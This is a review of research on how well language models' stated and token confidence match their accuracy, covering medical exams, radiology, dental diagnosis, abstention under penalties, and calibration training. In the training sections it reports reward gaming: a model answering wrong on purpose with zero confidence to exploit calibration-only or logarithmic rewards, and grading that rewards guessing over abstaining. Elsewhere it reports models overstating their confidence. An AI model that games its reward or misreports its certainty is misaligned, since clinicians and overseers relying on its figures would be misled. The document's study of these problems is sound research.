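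These results may not apply to current models. Bentegeac and colleagues ran their main tests in May and June 2024, and they had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not provide token probabilities. The models they tested also gave the answer letter without reasoning first. A reasoning model writes out its argument before answering, and once it has written that the answer is C, the probability of the letter C will be close to 1 even if the argument was doubtful. The advantage also shrank on Chinese exam questions for the smallest models, and Phi-3-Mini's token confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56.

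### Patients' questions about their scans

Patients who read their radiology reports online may ask a chatbot to explain them. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park et al., 2026) simulated this with 200 real reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o generated ten questions about each report, such as where in the body a finding was. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, gender, race and insurance and once without. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of its grades.

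The models gave accurate and complete answers to 98% of questions about terminology, but to only 82% of questions about how certain a diagnosis was. The correlation between stated confidence and answer quality was at most 0.124 for any model. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 out of 10 for 84% of its answers, and Grok rated its confidence 10 for 69%. Among answers that GPT-4o mini rated 8 or higher, 16.1% were inadequate, the same as among all its answers, so patients could not use its high ratings to identify the adequate ones.

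Shin and colleagues stress that 88% of the most serious errors came with a rating of at least 8, but almost all answers were rated that high. It is more informative to compare how often serious errors and answers overall received low ratings. By the paper's figures, about 3% of Claude's answers scored below 8, and these included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Claude's low ratings were therefore a useful warning, although the weak correlation does not show this. A high rating did not rule out a serious error, since the other 16 were rated at least 8.

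Gemini's grades agreed with the radiologists' final verdict on 90.5% of the answers the radiologists checked. But the radiologists had seen Gemini's reasons before settling their disagreements, so their verdict was not a fully independent check on the grades.

### Twenty attempts at an ultrasound case

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with images and a line or two about the patient. The models answered each case 20 times, so the researchers could compare stated confidence with agreement confidence. They also devised a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose a given answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose option A with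 an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80%, or 48%.

| Model | First answers right | AUROC: stated / agreement / hybrid | ECE: stated / agreement / hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.53 / 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.71 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.30 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.60 / 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.41 / 0.36 |

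Stated confidence here is the figure the model gave in its first run. Agreement ranked Gemini's answers much better than stated confidence did, but the two methods performed similarly for the other models. With only 94 cases, most of the AUROCs are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the small differences mean little. The hybrid score had the highest AUROC for three models, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases.

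The hybrid's lower ECE can also be explained by the multiplication itself, since multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number. These models were overconfident, so almost any method that lowered their scores would have reduced the error. Repetition is also slow. GPT-5 averaged 71 seconds for one run and 29 minutes for twenty, though Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results.

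Three of these models also took the Charité test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE rose from 0.06 on the exam questions to 0.34 on the ultrasound cases, GPT-5's from 0.06 to 0.18, and GPT-4o's from 0.13 to 0.47. The prompts differed, and the small number of cases adds some error, but neither is likely to explain increases this large. The main reason is probably the hard-easy effect, since the models got far more of the ultrasound cases wrong without lowering their confidence to match. Someone who chose Claude for its calibration on the exam would have trusted its ultrasound answers too much.

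### Four diseases that blister the mouth

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on the archived records of 200 patients from three Egyptian dental faculties, whereas ultrasound quizzes use selected teaching cases. Each patient had one of four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth, confirmed by biopsy, with 50 patients per disease. The models received a photograph and the clinical details but not the biopsy. They divided 100% among the four diseases and separately stated whether their confidence was low, moderate or high.

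Claude got 92% right and Gemini 86%. Claude also had the better Brier score averaged over the four diseases (0.047 against 0.056), though the difference could be due to chance. Gemini had a much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). The answers in each confidence category explain how Claude could have the better Brier score but the worse ECE.

| Confidence category | Claude: cases | Claude: right | Gemini: cases | Gemini: right |
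|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 92 | 72 | 52 |
| High (80–100%) | 88 | 88 | 128 | 120 |

Claude's large ECE of 0.25 came mostly from underconfidence. When it reported moderate confidence, it was right 98% of the time. Only 8% of its answers were wrong, and none of those were high-confidence answers. By the reasoning in the Charité paper, an ECE of 0.25 would mean that at least a quarter of its answers were confidently wrong. Gemini's ECE was a third of Claude's, but it made eight high-confidence errors.

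Claude's confidence would also be more useful to a dentist. A dentist who double-checked its 18 low-confidence cases would catch 14 of its 16 errors, whereas with Gemini she would have to check 72 cases to catch 20 of 28. Underconfidence is also easy to correct with past records. If each confidence category were assigned its observed accuracy as a percentage, the Brier score for Claude's chosen diagnosis would fall from 0.104 to about 0.025, while Gemini's would stay at about 0.11. The real gain would be smaller, because this calculation corrects the scores using the same cases it tests them on.

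The patients were real, but the task was artificial because every patient had one of the four diseases and the models were told this. A dentist would also have to consider other causes of a sore mouth. The equal number of patients with each disease also affected the results. In 12 of its 16 errors, Claude mistook linear IgA disease for mucous membrane pemphigoid. When Abou-Bakr and colleagues reweighted the results for a clinic where linear IgA disease made up 5% of cases instead of 25%, Claude's accuracy rose to almost 97%. Changing the mix of patients would also change its calibration.

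### From exams to patient records

Exam results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for ruling some out. If a model's confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones on questions with a single correct option, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated patient. A good result is harder to interpret, because the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts and included the right answer among the options. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, notes that answers in a clinic can be partly correct and can vary in how specific they are, which makes confidence in them harder to define.

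Extra information can also cause a model to make errors. In the radiology study by Shin and colleagues, adding age, gender, race and insurance raised the odds of an inadequate answer by about 11%, though the result was only just statistically significant. One model's answer for an 87-year-old patient included a rib fracture that wasn't in the report. Exam questions that contain only relevant information can't reveal this kind of error.

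Accuracy tends to be lower on hospital records than on exams. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, seven models rated the urgency of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, and the best agreed with the physicians 61.7% of the time. The physicians' ratings were the standard, though some may have been wrong. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested models on records from MIMIC, a public database of US hospital patients. Without further training, the models made the right diagnosis about 20% of the time, and the best correctly recognised diagnostic uncertainty in about 6% of cases.

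*CURA* (2026) observes that most work on predicting patients' risks with language models reports discrimination and pays little attention to calibration. Where researchers have measured calibration, models without task-specific training did badly. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average ECE of 0.239 across the sets of patient measurements in *TRIAGE* (2026). Discrimination was also weak in *GLoC-EHR* (2026), where language models without such training did far worse than models trained on patient records at predicting death, long stays and readmission. Asking them to reason step by step lowered their AUROC.

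*MedJev* (2026) tested language models on predicting deaths in hospital, and the errors were larger still. Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 0.426. The paper's own medical model did better, with an ECE of 0.286, but its average estimated risk was 31.2%, when only 2.6% of the patients died. The difference between those two percentages equals the ECE, so the model must have overestimated the risk at essentially every level of confidence. Recalibration cut its ECE to 0.007, but with so few deaths, giving every patient a risk of 2.6% would also produce an ECE near zero. The corrections also did not transfer reliably from one set of records to another, so a hospital would need its own outcome data to recalibrate a model, as it does for sepsis risk scores.

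An exam doesn't test whether a model can estimate the probability that a patient has a disease. A model's 95% confidence about which disease best fits a description can be justified even if the model can't estimate how many such patients have that disease. Doctors find this hard too. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared estimates from 553 clinicians and a language model of the chance of disease in five cases. For a patient with possible pneumonia, the model's median estimate was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%, against a reference range of 25% to 42%. After a positive test, both rose to 95%, against a reference range of 46% to 65%. A clinician who saw the model's figure in such a case would probably have found it reasonable, because clinicians' own estimates were also too high.

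## What a language model's stated percentage measures

When Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models on medical licensing questions, token confidence ranked the answers better than stated confidence did. Other comparisons have favoured stated confidence. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure token confidence, because the probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, by Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang, measures how much that text affects the probability.

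### One answer after different prompts

Suppose a researcher asks a model which river flows through Vienna, and requests a short guess and the probability that it is right. The model writes "Danube" and 0.9, and the researcher marks the answer right. Keeping the answer, the 0.9 and the mark fixed, she then measures the probability the model assigns to the word "Danube" after different prompts. After just the question and "Answer:", that probability may be low, because the model would often start a full sentence instead. After the original request for a short guess, followed by "Guess:", it will probably be much higher, even though the model has the same information about Vienna in both cases.

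Kim and Kang did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. That made 20 combinations, with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The table shows averages over the 20.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC of token confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", all in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
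| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence is clearly better after the bare question, while token confidence is better after the original request. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the text before the answer must change how the answers rank by confidence, as well as raising the scores overall. Token confidence ranked the answers better after the original request in all 20 combinations. The better method changed between the two prompts in 8 combinations by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain, and in 5 more by a smaller margin.

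Most of the change came from telling the model to give a short guess. Also asking for a probability made almost no difference to the ranking. This fits the idea that, after a question with no added instructions, token confidence partly measures how likely the model is to use that particular wording.

The method with the lower expected calibration error (ECE) also changed in 8 combinations. Token confidence was too low after the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations and too high after the original request in all 20. Which prompt gave better-calibrated token confidence depended on how hard the questions were. It was usually the original request when the models got more than half the answers right, but never when they got fewer than half right.

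Kim and Kang discuss two earlier comparisons that seem to disagree. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than the model's probabilities, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token confidence better on less common questions. Kim and Kang did not rerun these studies, so they haven't shown that either is wrong. But a claim that one method is better means little without the full prompt, and some published comparisons omit where the token probabilities were read.

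For a system that scores its own answers, the relevant prompt is the one that produced them. Token confidence did somewhat better with that prompt, at least for these models, which answered without reasoning at length. The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker when the models chose a lettered option, and the method with the higher AUROC never changed. Bentegeac and colleagues used lettered options, so their result is less exposed to this problem than results from free-text answers.

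### Predicting the decision better than the truth

A language model's stated confidence can predict what the model will do with an answer even when it is a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two relationships in an experiment at Google DeepMind. A model first answered a question. In a separate request, it saw the question and its answer again and rated how likely the answer was to be right, either by choosing from ten labels, such as "highly likely" for 80% to 90%, or by writing a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentioned abstaining. In a final request, the model saw the question and answer once more and chose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

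Each rating can then be tested on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and on how well it separates answers the model gave from answers it withheld. Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Their label ratings had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness. The AUROC for the later decision to give or withhold the answer was 0.05 to 0.26 higher in all eight combinations of model and question set. Token confidence had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness and typically predicted the decision about equally well.

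Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on four question sets. Their ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 0.16. The standard final request included a call for caution and a warning that some questions had no correct option, but the pattern also held for the non-reasoning models when the wording was neutral.

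Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. The ratings also contained some information about correctness, since they separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

However, even a perfectly calibrated percentage would predict the model's decision better than it predicts correctness if the model used it to decide. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 50% in another 100, of which 50 are right. It withholds every answer below 60%. The percentage then predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, because there are right and wrong answers at both confidence levels. This gap of 0.34 is larger than any that Kumaran found with the label ratings, even though the percentages here are perfectly calibrated.

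Kumaran tests for this problem in the non-reasoning models. He uses token confidence to predict each rating and keeps only the part that token confidence can't predict. If a rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness, and token confidence captured the model's evidence about correctness, this remainder should predict nothing. It predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49.

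This is good evidence against the simplest alternative, but it doesn't rule out another. An answer may be familiar to a model for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, and that familiarity could both raise the model's rating and make it more likely to give the answer. The remainder would then predict the decision but not whether the answer is right, as Kumaran found. The rating would still be an estimate of correctness, though a bad one, and Kumaran notes that an estimate doesn't have to be accurate to count as confidence. The similarity of the two requests may also matter. The model's finished answer is part of its input when it rates and when it decides, whereas token confidence is measured as the model answers, and the Seoul results show how much the surrounding text can change a score.

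Kumaran also examined the internal activity of two of the models. In Gemma 4, an open Google model, a simple classifier used the activity just after the model had answered, before it received the final request, to predict the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Just before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appears only once the model has answered. Pushing the activity towards the pattern associated with low ratings, after removing the part shared with token confidence, made Gemma abstain more often.

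These results make it unlikely that the link between ratings and decisions is a coincidence of wording. They don't settle whether the internal state is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right. In either case, for a doctor reading the percentage, a high figure is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), also found that stated and token confidence each helped predict whether four models would abstain, although stated confidence was a worse predictor than token confidence of whether an answer was right.

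### Answering when errors are expensive

If a model's confidence guides its decisions, the model should withhold more answers when the penalty for mistakes is higher. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a method they call RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer scored 1 point, "ABSTAIN" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. The models either answered and stated their confidence or abstained.

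If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10 and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 10/(1 + 10), or about 91%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 stated 76% confidence on average when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more. At 76% confidence and a penalty of 10, the expected score for answering is 0.76 − 2.4, or about −1.6, so by its own stated confidence the model should abstain.

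The models answered almost everything anyway. At penalties of 10 or more, DeepSeek's choice to answer or abstain matched the one implied by its stated confidence only 12% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest match, at 62%, but this isn't evidence of caution, because a model that nearly always answers will match whenever it states high enough confidence, even if that confidence is unjustified. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

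As the penalty rose, stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because a penalty for mistakes doesn't change the chance of making one. The models failed in deciding whether to answer, so Wang and colleagues also applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer with stated confidence below the threshold. They divided the scores by one plus the penalty to make them comparable. On Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, DeepSeek's average score rose from −0.61 to −0.03, and the other nine models improved too.

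Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' percentages contain useful information that the models don't use when deciding whether to answer. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence for this, because all ten models scored below 0 even with the rule, and a system that always abstained would have scored 0. The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are stronger evidence. The rule raised every model's average score over all penalties, and nine of the ten averaged above 0 with it, though any rule that stopped answering at high penalties would have produced some of that gain.

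The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Kumaran tested whether a model withholds the answers it rates lowest, and found that stated confidence predicts abstention. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model withholds more answers as the penalty rises, and found that models hardly abstain at all. A model that always abstains below 20% confidence and never above it would do perfectly on Kumaran's test and fail RiskEval. The settings also differed. Kumaran's models decided whether to abstain in a separate step, with their answer shown to them and usually with a warning to be careful, and some withheld most of their answers. In RiskEval, the models had to solve the problem and decide whether to abstain in one response.

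Models in RiskEval answered even when they stated well under 91% confidence and a mistake would lose them 10 points or more, so their "readiness to commit" depended little on the stakes. A hospital that wants its software to hold back doubtful answers would do better to set the threshold in program code than to describe the consequences of mistakes to the model and let it decide when to answer.

### Whose answer the model is rating

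Chat software labels text as coming from the user or the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* to test whether a model rates an answer as more likely to be right when the answer appears to be its own. They gave six open models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer, placed either in the user's message or in the model's earlier reply, and asked each model how confident it was that the answer was right.

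The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Their confidence rose by an average of 26 percentage points ("up to 26%" in the paper) when they chose from a scale of words running from "very low" to "very high". When they wrote a percentage, the average rise was 18 points, ranging from 1.5 for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 for the larger Qwen3. In a smaller check on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, confidence rose by 11 points for percentages and 22 for words. Models also tend to agree with users, which would have made the rise smaller.

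The researchers attributed each of the four options to the model in turn, so three out of four of its supposed answers were wrong, and many were answers it would not have chosen. On such a set, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings improves its calibration. Presenting the model's answer as the user's did improve calibration, but the gain on these questions may overstate how much it would help in ordinary use. The difference in confidence doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format. When the same questions had no options, stated percentages still rose by an average of 16.5 points.

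Some of the preference may be for the answer's content rather than its apparent author. In another part of *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, the models rated answers without being told who had written them, and they rated their own wrong answers 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answers.

In the same test, when the model rated an answer that someone else supplied, its percentage depended only weakly on whether the answer was correct. Correct answers received an average of 5.6 points more than plausible wrong ones. Supplying a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form, such as an alternative name, raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice as much. If a doctor types in her own diagnosis and asks a model how likely it is to be right, the figure may depend heavily on her wording.

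### The effect of a persona

Developers often tell a model to play a role, such as an experienced specialist. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and a Llama 3 model by having them answer questions as different kinds of people, such as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes about these groups, while their accuracy stayed the same.

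These models are now old, and newer ones may respond less. But a user could not detect this fault from the answers. If two hospitals install the same model and only one tells it to act as a senior consultant, the model's percentages may differ between them even though its answers are equally good. A calibration test run under one set of instructions may therefore not apply after the instructions change.

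### A score based on decisions

If people will use a model's stated percentage to decide which answers to accept, a test can score the percentage by the results of those decisions. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which does this across every possible threshold. A user with threshold t accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least t. Scoring follows RiskEval's answer-or-abstain rule, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for accepting a wrong answer. In BAS, the user decides whether to accept each answer, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model itself abstains.

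The score averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. If the model states confidence s, only users with thresholds up to s accept the answer, so a right answer scores s. A wrong answer scores s + ln(1 − s), which is the sum of the penalties over thresholds from 0 to s.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.32 |
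| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 |

Like the Brier score, this one rewards honest reporting. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s equals p, so reporting any other value lowers the expected score. Unlike the Brier score, it penalizes overconfidence far more than underconfidence. Stating too low a figure for a right answer loses at most 1 point, while the loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated figure approaches 100%.

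In the earlier example of twenty answers, the overconfident system, which stated 90% on ten answers and 60% on the other ten, has a Behavioral Alignment Score of 0.221. Always stating 65% gives 0.283, and correcting the 90% to 70% gives 0.286. Yet the overconfident system was more useful than the constant 65% for a user who loses 2 points per error. The score does not reflect this because it averages over all thresholds, so Wu and colleagues let testers give more weight to the thresholds that matter in a particular use.

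Because the penalty is unlimited, a single wrong answer given with near-certain confidence can dominate the result, a drawback noted in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score. In the twenty-answer example, one error at 99.99% would subtract more than the best of the three systems scores on all twenty answers. An error at 100% would make the score minus infinity, and in Kumaran's experiment, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one set of questions. Testers therefore have to cap the percentages, and the choice between a cap of 99% and one of 99.99% can change a model's score considerably.

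A negative score means that, averaged over the thresholds, a user would have done better by rejecting every answer. All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested had negative scores on a set of short factual questions, though the larger ones had positive scores on medical exam questions. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 12% of the answers right and scored −5.06, about the same as if it had stated 99.9% confidence every time.

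## Training language models to state accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all successful versions of this method give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence percentage stated alongside the answer does not affect this score, so the training does nothing to make the percentage match the model's actual accuracy.

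### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the same scoring encourages a model to guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and can narrow each of the other 400 to four equally likely candidates. The first model answers the 600, says "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60%. The second guesses on the other 400, gets 100 right and 300 wrong, and scores 70%. If the scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would have 600 points and the second 400.

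Some of the guesses are on questions about facts that barely appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such errors to the first stage of training, because no pattern in the text allows a model to work out a birthday it has barely seen. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, their theory predicts that a model that has completed only that stage will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

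Later training could teach the model to abstain, but right-or-wrong scoring gives it an incentive to guess, because a guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Access to a search engine doesn't remove that incentive when the search finds nothing useful. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes a version of this argument.

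### A reward for stating the true probability

Damani and colleagues add a Brier score penalty to the training reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that value. A right answer therefore scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.84 and −0.36.

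If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. For a given answer, the model does best by stating the true probability, which gives an average score of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, stating those probabilities gives average scores of 0.49 and 0.16.

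The reward needs the point for a right answer because a model rewarded only for a low Brier score could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could be exploited in this way.

Some proper scores cannot replace the Brier score here. With the logarithmic penalty, an honest report earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is −0.19 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0, so a model with an even chance of being right would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The same applies to any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more points for right answers shrinks this range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

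Even with the Brier score, the incentive to be accurate is weak on very hard questions. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under ordinary scoring, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. In the experiments, this weaker incentive made little difference to accuracy.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

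Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so training regularly included questions the model had little chance of answering. After answering each question, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, then stated its confidence.

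They compared the result with a model that was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and then asked for its confidence as a percentage. They also tried replacing that percentage with the model's token confidence, or with the output of a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first was right. In the table, "unfamiliar" means the average over six other sets of questions on trivia, common sense, maths and science.

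| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with token confidence | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
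| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 is weak evidence that the model learned to tell which of its answers were correct. After ordinary training, its ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, so it must have stated about 100% confidence nearly every time. Always stating 62% would also have brought the ECE close to zero, with a Brier score of about 0.235. Training with the calibration reward gave a Brier score of 0.21, so the stated percentages carried some information about individual answers, but not much.

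On unfamiliar questions, the model ranked its answers about as well as before (AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.68), but its percentages no longer matched its accuracy (ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21). Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high and that the model may still give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

Most of the gain came from the calibration reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained on this reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

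The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems. The calibration reward lowered ECE on maths from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, but a second model reached an AUROC of 0.78. First training the model briefly on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis closed that gap, but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of its earlier abilities. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

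### When the model never tries a low number

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per maths question from three small open models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also received high scores.

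Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, but states 95% confidence in 99 attempts out of 100 and 40% in the other. The calibration reward would favour 40%, but if the training takes 32 attempts at the question, there is a 72% chance that none of them states 40%, and the model learns nothing about that figure. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified form of the training, in which the push towards any number is proportional to how often the model already produces it.

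They trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and found that it kept using a few high confidence scores. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC did not rise during training, and conclude that the model had only shifted its scores to match its average accuracy. Their final tests don't support so strong a claim, because AUROC across eight sets of maths problems was 0.72 before training and 0.82 after it.

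Their remedy is a stage of ordinary supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right response gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The researchers then select equal numbers of responses at each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns the target confidence from every response, but the reasoning only from the right ones.

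Adding this stage to training with the calibration reward lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight sets of general questions, it lowered ECE from 0.31 to 0.18 but raised AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.71. The stage also improved both measures for four other calibration rewards.

On the general questions, the supervised stage alone lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered AUROC from the untrained model's 0.66 to 0.61. This suggests the stage works partly by lowering confidence on all answers, which helps on any subject where the model is often wrong. The model learned to rank answers on unfamiliar subjects through reinforcement learning.

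### Training on repeated samples

A model that learns from targets alone also needs examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to give Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the benefit of repeated sampling without having to sample repeatedly for every question. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Its target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were.

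Cacioli preregistered the experiment, including a stopping rule. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, he planned to keep only the questions where the model's most common answer was right. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, and the model learned to state high confidence every time. On 1,000 new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which counted as a failure under the preregistered rule.

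He then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions. He made this change after seeing the results and labels it exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 in a control that shuffled the targets among the questions, so the model had learned more than a new way of formatting its replies. But it gave only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%, and its answers were right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. Replacing each level with its accuracy in past records would correct these errors of about 18 points, but there would still be only two levels.

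Accuracy on trivia again fell to about 50%. It fell just as far when the training included only questions with right answers, so imitating wrong answers probably wasn't the main cause.

Despite the paper's title, the method also relies on correct answers as well as agreement. Cacioli's targets count right answers, so they require an answer key, which agreement confidence does not. This explains the almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 that he reports for the ten samples, since they measure how often the model gets that very question right. Nobody would know that rate for a new question.

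On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions not included in the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which is unlikely to reflect knowledge gained from 2,000 trivia questions. The training also changed how the model wrote its answers, which Cacioli lists as a possible explanation.

### Reading the model's internal estimate

A model's internal activity can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence percentage doesn't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tried to use that information without retraining, in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

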